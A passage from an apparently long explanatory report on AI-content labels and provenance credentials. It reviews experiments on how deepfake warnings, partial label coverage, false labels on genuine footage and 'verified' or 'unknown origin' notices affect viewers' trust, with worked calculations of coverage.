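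A newer and much larger test also used images. In *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues showed news previews to 6,114 people in the US, the UK and Norway in late 2024. Under the photographs, participants saw either no credentials, a small logo, basic details such as the source and date, or a full panel with information about verification and edits. The articles came from outlets with high public trust, such as BBC News in the UK, and outlets with low public trust, such as The Sun.

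Credentials made people rate the images as more transparent and credible, and increased their trust in the outlet. This is consistent with the earlier study, which found a small gain for accurate posts with normal records in mixed feeds. However, Trattner and colleagues used no AI-generated images, so their experiment can't show whether credentials help people recognize a fake. The researchers also filled in missing metadata themselves, and participants had no obvious way to tell. A credential could presumably also increase trust in an image whose signer had entered false details.

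These results suggest that a valid credential could help viewers trust the museum's genuine archive film. It is less clear whether many viewers would use one to learn how the generated bridge clip was made. Few Instagram users open the "AI info" label, and viewers have even less time to open a panel during a video than when looking at a photograph.

### From a survey to a feed

A small label in a feed will probably affect viewers less than a warning in a survey. In the video experiments, the warning came before the video and participants could hardly avoid it. Spearing and colleagues acknowledge that real warnings are often subtle and may go unnoticed.

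A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Let c be the share of deepfakes that carry a label, n the share of viewers who notice it, and w the effect of the label on those who do. The average effect across all views is then

c × n × w

In Experiment 2 by Clark and Lewandowsky, the specific warning lowered the guilt rating by 1.52 points. In the audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, a third of deepfakes on risky topics had a platform label. If everybody noticed those labels and reacted as strongly as people did in the experiment, the average reduction across all these deepfakes would be about 0.5 points. It would be about 0.13 points if only a quarter of viewers noticed. The quarter is an assumption, since none of these studies measured how many people notice a label in a real feed. Even so, labelling more deepfakes and making the labels more visible could easily matter more than improving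 the wording.

The fake itself may also have more influence in a survey than on a platform. Participants had to watch the whole video, and Clark and Lewandowsky excluded 93 people across their three experiments for failing an attention check. Many people in a feed would have swiped away before Carter confessed. The deepfake's harm and the warning's benefit are therefore both likely to be smaller per view on a platform, though a popular video can reach millions of people.

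Participants' answers may also be misleading. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), a study of face images, points out that most experiments rely on what people report after seeing the content. Researchers can't tell from such reports whether a label changed what people perceive or only what they are willing to say. Someone who has just read a deepfake warning can easily guess the expected answer to "Do you think the video was a deepfake?"

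Some features of real platforms could make labels more effective. Viewers may already know enough about a politician to doubt a fake, and they can read other people's comments or look for news reports. But they also see many labels, and Wittenberg and colleagues cite research suggesting that repetition may weaken labels' effect. Participants in their own study saw a single post, at a time when many Americans were still unfamiliar with generative AI.

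Clark and Lewandowsky conclude that regulators should consider measures beyond labelling, such as removing or prohibiting deepfakes. Their experiments did not test removal, and removing a video can't undo the impression it left on people who have already watched it. But the results weaken the case for relying on a label when a deepfake shows a real person confessing to something they never did, since even a prominent warning would probably only reduce the harm.

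## Checking effects on unlabelled and genuine video

Labelling some videos can lead viewers to judge unlabelled ones more authentic, which is called the implied authenticity effect. If Meta had labelled one fake video of the war between Israel and Iran but missed another, viewers might have trusted the second more because they assumed Meta would have labelled it if it were fake.

Correct labels may also do harm. Viewers who see an AI label on the museum's accurate clip of the collapsing bridge might doubt that the bridge collapsed. People who have learned to expect AI video may reject genuine footage, particularly if the person it embarrasses calls it fake.

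Most experiments on unlabelled fakes and accurate content have used still images. There is some evidence from video on how people judge genuine footage.

### What a missing label should tell a viewer

How much a missing label should reassure viewers depends mainly on the share of deepfakes that platforms label. In the 2026 audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, 43 of 400 posts on risky topics (10.8%) were deepfakes, and platforms had labelled 14 of them. If no other posts had labels, 29 of the 386 unlabelled posts (7.5%) were deepfakes, so a missing label should have reassured viewers only slightly.

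If d is the share of posts that are deepfakes and c is label coverage, then

chance that an unlabelled post is a deepfake = d(1 − c) / (1 − dc)

Put another way, a missing label multiplies the odds that a post is a deepfake by 1 − c. A platform that labels a third of deepfakes cuts those odds by a third, and one that labels 90% cuts them by 90%:

| Label coverage | Unlabelled deepfakes in 400 posts | Chance that an unlabelled post is a deepfake |
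|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 10.8% |
| 33%, as in the audit | 29 | 7.5% |
| 50% | About 22 | 5.7% |
| 90% | About 4 | 1.2% |

At 90% coverage, about one unlabelled post in 84 would be a deepfake, compared with one in 13 at the audit's coverage, so viewers would have good reason to trust unlabelled posts more. That trust might make each unlabelled deepfake more convincing, but there would be about four instead of 29.

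The 7.5% is approximate. Roughly 9% of the risk-related posts in the audit had a label. Some of those labelled posts were not deepfakes, and allowing for them raises the figure to 8.0%. The audit's sample was also small, so true coverage could be anywhere between 20% and 47%, which would put the figure between about 6% and 9%.

Average coverage can also mislead viewers about the clips that matter most, because people who want to deceive have the strongest reason to avoid a label. Suppose a platform labels 90% of all deepfakes but only 20% of those presented as breaking news. If deepfakes are as common among breaking-news posts as in the audit, an unlabelled breaking-news post has an 8.8% chance of being a deepfake. Viewers who relied on the platform's overall record would trust such posts far too much.

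### How viewers respond to a missing label

In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) tested whether people draw conclusions from missing labels. In April 2025 they showed 12 Instagram-style posts to 877 Instagram users in Germany. Six posts contained real news photographs, and six contained AI-generated or AI-altered images, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring.

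A control group saw no labels. Two other groups saw labels on three of the six AI images, chosen at random. The labels read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. Participants rated whether the event in each picture had taken place, on a scale that the researchers converted to 0 to 1.

| Image | Change compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| AI image labelled "AI-generated" | −0.091 |
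| AI image labelled "Misleading" | −0.093 |
| Any unlabelled image | +0.019 |
| Unlabelled real photograph | +0.024 |
| Unlabelled AI image | +0.011, not statistically significant |

The labels lowered the perceived authenticity of AI images by 0.27 to 0.28 standard deviations, and the two wordings worked equally well. The perceived authenticity of unlabelled images rose by 0.057 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.014 to 0.100. This implied authenticity effect was therefore distinguishable from zero, but only about a fifth as large as the direct effect.

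Much of that effect may even be useful, because it was clearest for real photographs, which viewers ought to believe. Pawelczyk and colleagues did not show that unlabelled AI images gained credibility, but they didn't rule it out, because the gains for real and AI images did not differ by a statistically significant amount. They acknowledge that their study was too small to settle the question.

Participants also reacted less than the missing labels justified. Half of the images in the control group were AI-made, compared with three of the nine unlabelled images in the other groups. Someone who knew these proportions, but could tell nothing from the pictures, should have raised their estimate of the chance that an unlabelled image was real from 50% to 67%. The actual rise was about 2 points on a 100-point scale. A smaller rise was reasonable, because participants did not know how many AI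 images the researchers had left unlabelled and could also look for visual clues. But the result does not suggest that people trusted unlabelled images too much.

In the audit, a missing label raised the chance that a post was not a deepfake from 89.2% to 92.5%, which justified about 3 points more trust. If 90% of deepfakes were labelled, a missing label would justify almost 10 points more. If viewers' trust stayed at the level measured in Germany, their reaction to a missing label would be about right for today's coverage but much too weak if nearly all deepfakes were labelled. This comparison is rough because a quarter of the posts in the labelled groups had a label, compared with about 9% of the risk-related posts in the audit.

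The same results suggest that partial labelling would still reduce belief in deepfakes overall. Across the audit's 43 deepfakes, labels on 14 would lower belief by a total of about 1.3 (14 × 0.092), while belief in the other 29 would rise by a total of about 0.55 (29 × 0.019). The rise would outweigh the fall only if labels covered less than about 17% of deepfakes. This rough estimate assumes that every deepfake gets the same number of views and that viewers notice labels as often as they did in the experiment.

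The sample was also young and skilled at using the internet, with an average age of 31 and only four people aged 65 or over. Older participants tended to rate images as more authentic, so people at greater risk from fakes might respond differently.

Two other studies tested the effect on unlabelled images. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* describes two survey experiments in which 11,044 people judged political news posts. Partial labelling again made unlabelled content seem more authentic. In a sample this large, even a very small effect can be statistically significant, so the finding is better evidence that the effect exists than that it is large enough to matter.

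*It Works When It Works*, a 2025 study of political images by Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong, tested whether labelling some AI images affects whether people think unlabelled AI images were made by a human. It found a total effect close to zero, and the analysis suggests that two reactions cancelled out. Seeing labels led people to assume that unlabelled images were human-made, but it also made them more suspicious of images in general.

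This explanation is plausible, but showing that two opposing effects exist is harder than measuring their combined effect. It also fits the German results better than it first seems to, since neither study found a significant overall gain for unlabelled AI images. If the balance between trust and suspicion depends on what people have recently seen, the same labels could make viewers more trusting in one feed and more doubtful in another.

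### True claims and false captions

The museum's AI-made bridge clip is accurate, while the false caption on the old flood footage makes genuine video misleading. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of post using still images. In April 2025, 1,354 people from the United States and the EU judged whether the claims in 24 posts were true. Twelve posts had AI images and 12 had human-made images, with six true and six false claims in each group.

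One group saw no labels, and another saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI image. For a third group, one in three AI images lacked the label and one in three human-made images wrongly had it. The researchers told even the group without labels that some images might be AI-generated, so awareness of AI alone can't explain the differences between groups.

The table compares people who saw no labels with the other two groups combined. It gives the approximate chance of a correct answer for a typical participant and post, calculated from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model:

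| Post | No labels | Some posts labelled |
|---|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | 84% | 86% |
| True claim, AI image | 45% | 40% |
| False claim, human-made image | 72% | 68% |
| True claim, human-made image | 35% | 36% |

Only the first three differences are statistically significant. Labels helped people reject false claims with AI images, but made them less willing to believe true claims with them. Labels also made people more likely to accept false claims illustrated with human-made images, which is the problem with the flood footage.

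Better label coverage would not solve that problem, because the flood footage is genuine and needs no AI label. Better coverage could make the problem worse if viewers took the missing label as a sign that the caption was true. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that people may trust the platform to label every false claim, or that AI labels may distract them from older forms of deception.

Participants seem to have used the label as a shortcut, treating it as a hint that the claim was false. But half of the claims were true whether the image was AI-generated or human-made, so an image's origin gave no information about the claim's truth. Participants' ability to tell true claims from false ones fell slightly, from 0.47 to 0.41 on a measure where 0 means guessing (p = 0.046). Labels had no significant effect on how confident they felt or on their general readiness to call a claim true.

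The shortcut might work better on a real platform. If most realistic AI videos on some subject accompany false claims, viewers have reason to be more suspicious of a labelled one. The experiment shows what happens without that link, as would be the case when museums and teachers use AI reconstructions.

Viewers can also have good reason to believe an accurate post less once it is labelled. If they took the museum's clip for archive film, they would have treated it as evidence that the bridge collapsed, and they are right to stop doing so when they see the label. They would be wrong only if they also doubted the inquiry report the clip is based on. Most of the experiments gave participants no comparable source, so their answers don't show how much of the lost belief was a mistake.

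The 11,044-person study also found that labels reduced people's belief in posts with true claims and their willingness to share them. But Sanderson and colleagues found that labels changed what people thought about an image's origin without changing how truthful they thought it was or how likely they were to engage with it.

Participants in the studies answered different questions, which probably explains part of the disagreement. Those in Germany said whether an event had happened, those in the study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues judged a written claim, and those in the study by Sanderson and colleagues answered separate questions about origin and truth. Asking about both may remind people that origin and truth are different. The mix of posts also matters, because a label looks more like a warning when many of the surrounding posts are false. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also wrote true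 captions for AI images that had originally accompanied false claims, so some of those posts may have seemed odd.

A label may barely reduce a publisher's audience even if it lowers belief in a particular post. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 UK adults the same article with either a news agency photograph or a matching AI image. Some saw a credit for the photograph or a label on the AI image. Demand for the outlet's newsletter changed little on average. Participants remembered the picture's origin poorly, so many may not have paid attention to the label.

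Results from text are less reassuring. ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* reports that, in an experiment with 433 people, AI labels lowered trust in accurate posts about food safety and disease and raised it in false ones. This result may not carry over to video, which viewers can inspect for visual flaws.

### Genuine footage with a false warning

A platform that labels genuine footage as AI-made gives viewers a reason to disbelieve something that happened. The video experiments by Clark and Lewandowsky included people who saw the genuine recording of John Carter's confession after a warning. Some read a general reminder that deepfakes exist, and others read that this particular video was a deepfake, which was untrue. As before, both ratings run from −3 to +3:

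| Genuine recording with | People | "Carter is guilty" | "The video is a deepfake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 39 | 2.18 | 0.33 |
| General warning | 39 | 1.49 | −0.18 |
| False deepfake warning | 38 | 1.29 | 0.97 |

People who saw the control video, in which noise drowned out the confession, gave an average guilt rating of −0.29. The false warning therefore removed about 36% of the genuine recording's influence, while the same warning removed 63% of the deepfake's. The groups were too small to show that this gap was more than chance, so viewers may discount a genuine video after a false warning almost as much as they discount a deepfake after a true one.

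The general warning removed about 28% of the genuine recording's influence without making people significantly more or less likely to call it a deepfake.

The effect was weaker for the influencer video. When Clark and Lewandowsky wrongly described Amelia Palmer's genuine confession as a deepfake, the average rating for whether someone had seen her eating meat fell from 2.00 to 1.56, and suspicion that the video was fake rose from −0.60 to −0.39. Neither change was statistically significant, although each group had nearly 60 people. Carter's confession seemed to come from a hidden camera in a bar, while Palmer spoke directly to her followers, which may have made his easier to dismiss. If so, wrong labels could do the most damage to rough footage from witnesses, which might also be hard to classify automatically.

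The image studies partly agree. Sanderson and colleagues found that an AI label reduced perceived human involvement whether or not AI had made the picture. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found no significant difference in how accurately people judged claims shown with human-made images when some of those images were mislabelled. But each participant in the group shown wrong labels saw only four mislabelled human-made images, so the study could easily have missed an effect.

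People also have trouble noticing whether a platform labels accurately. Among participants who saw only correct labels, 67% thought they had seen unlabelled AI images, and 49% thought they had seen human-made images wrongly labelled. In the group where a third of the labels were wrong, the figures were only slightly higher, at 72% and 53%. The wording of the questions may have encouraged people to say yes. Even so, viewers who can't tell perfect labelling from labelling with many errors are unlikely to work out a platform's coverage from their feeds.

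Users worry less about wrong labels than missing ones. Among survey participants who saw labels, 34% thought leaving an AI image unlabelled was the worse error, 17% thought labelling a human-made image as AI was worse, and 48% thought the two were equally bad. In earlier focus groups with 18 people, one group worried that wrong labels on historic photographs could make people question events such as the Holocaust. Wrong labels on the museum's genuine archive film could raise similar doubts about the events it shows.

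### Looking for fakes

Viewers can mistake genuine video for AI-generated video even when they see no label or warning. In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 40 adults as they watched five-second clips. Half of the clips were real, and the other half were recreations of the same scenes by Google's Veo 3.1. None showed identifiable people.

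Participants first watched 20 clips normally and described each in a sentence. They then watched 20 others and said whether AI had made them. They were right 66.4% of the time, calling about 31% of real clips AI-made and about 36% of AI clips real. These shares come from the paper's main text and conflict with one figure caption, according to which wrongly rejecting real clips was the more common error.

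Looking for fakes changed how people watched. In AI clips, their eyes moved further between points and rested on each one more briefly. In one clip, a burning stick bursts a balloon while part of the apparatus changes from one stick to two. People watching normally looked mostly at the balloon, while those looking for AI spread their attention more widely and looked more at the faulty sticks.

Shi and colleagues conclude that awareness of AI alone may lead people to search videos for errors instead of watching them as they normally would. The detection task always came second, so practice or tiredness may explain some of the difference. For real clips, the main change was smaller pupils, which the researchers interpret as less mental effort. They also explicitly told people to look for AI, which a label in a feed does not do. If labels do encourage people to search for errors, viewers may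 notice more flaws but take in less of what a genuine news clip shows.

People can also overestimate how much content is AI-made. In *Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic*, 1,800 people viewed political images, half of which were AI-made, and judged 59% to be AI-made. They recognized 82% of the AI images but mistook 36% of the authentic photographs for AI. They often made this mistake with photographs that conflicted with their political views.

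### When the person in the video calls it fake

Someone shown doing wrong in a genuine video can exploit these doubts by calling it a deepfake. Researchers call the benefit of such a lie the "liar's dividend". Clark and Lewandowsky consider their results consistent with this idea, because a false warning made a genuine confession less damaging.

The experiments tested a warning that appeared to come from a social media platform, not a denial from Carter. A politician has an obvious motive to lie, so many people would presumably find a denial less convincing than a platform's warning. Supporters may be easier to persuade, since people tend to reject photographs that conflict with their politics. The experiments therefore provide indirect evidence about denials by public figures, and don't show how often those denials succeed.

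The effect of the general warning suggests that a politician might weaken a video's credibility just by saying that "anyone can fake a video now", without convincing anyone that it is fake.

Partial label coverage makes it harder to rebut a politician who falsely claims that an embarrassing video is AI-generated. If a platform labels only a third of deepfakes, a missing label is weak evidence that the video is genuine. At 90% coverage, a missing label would be much stronger evidence, unless the politician blamed somebody skilled enough to avoid detection. If the platform mistakenly labelled the genuine video as AI-generated, the politician could cite that label as proof that it was fake.

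### Telling viewers that coverage is partial

A platform could explain that it misses many AI videos and that a missing label doesn't mean a clip is real. Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend teaching users that AI labels indicate origin, not that the content is false, and call for research on whether this would prevent the side effects they found. Such explanations could help both the museum's clip and viewers of the flood footage, if people remembered them while scrolling.

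The wording would need care, because a vague statement that some unlabelled videos are fake resembles the general warning that weakened Carter's genuine confession. An estimate, such as "we label about a third of deepfakes on news topics", would be more useful. Viewers could then see that a missing label is weak evidence that a video is genuine, without concluding that most unlabelled videos are fake. Platforms would have to measure and publish the share of deepfakes they label.

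Labels could also explain what AI did. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* recommends giving this context to avoid needless doubt. For the museum, "AI reconstruction based on the inquiry report" would be much better than "AI info". But the platform would have to rely on the museum's own description.

### Labelling verified footage

Marking genuine footage could reduce the implied authenticity effect by giving viewers a more direct sign of authenticity than a missing AI label. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite a 2020 study of news headlines by Pennycook and others, in which warnings on some false headlines made headlines without warnings seem more accurate. Adding "verified" labels to some true headlines removed that effect. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing similar labels on images, such as "Human-made".

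The missing-label calculation shows why this could work. If v is the share of genuine posts with a verified label, and no deepfake gets one, the odds that a post with neither label is a deepfake are the original odds multiplied by (1 − c) / (1 − v). When v equals c, the absence of a label doesn't change the odds. At the audit's coverage of 33%, verified labels on a third of genuine posts would therefore return the chance that an unlabelled post is a deepfake to its original 10.8%.

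If platforms verified many more genuine posts, unlabelled ones would start to look suspicious. With verified labels on 80% of genuine posts and AI label coverage still at 33%, an unlabelled post would have a 29% chance of being a deepfake. The museum's archive film and footage from a witness with an old phone would both be unlabelled, so viewers might wrongly suspect them. Raising AI label coverage to 90% would reduce the chance to about 6%, even with 80% of genuine posts verified.

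A "verified" label might also make the false caption on the flood footage more convincing, because viewers could easily assume the label covers the caption too. A label such as "recorded with a camera" would at least be narrower.

### An "unknown origin" state

A platform could instead write "unknown origin" on every video without reliable provenance information. This would stop viewers from assuming that a missing label meant the platform had checked the clip and found it genuine, but it would not give them new evidence. In the simplified version of the audit, 386 of 400 posts would carry the notice, and 7.5% of those would be deepfakes, the same share as without the notice.

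Viewers would probably learn to ignore a notice on 96% of posts. If they did pay attention to it, they might treat it as a general warning and trust genuine footage less. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, incomplete provenance records lowered belief in accurate posts. A neutral notice might reduce trust less, because an unknown origin sounds less suspicious than an unrecorded edit.

The notice would make more sense in a panel that viewers open to check a clip. Someone deciding whether to share a video of ruined buildings could learn that the platform had found no record of where the video came from, and that most genuine videos have no such record either.
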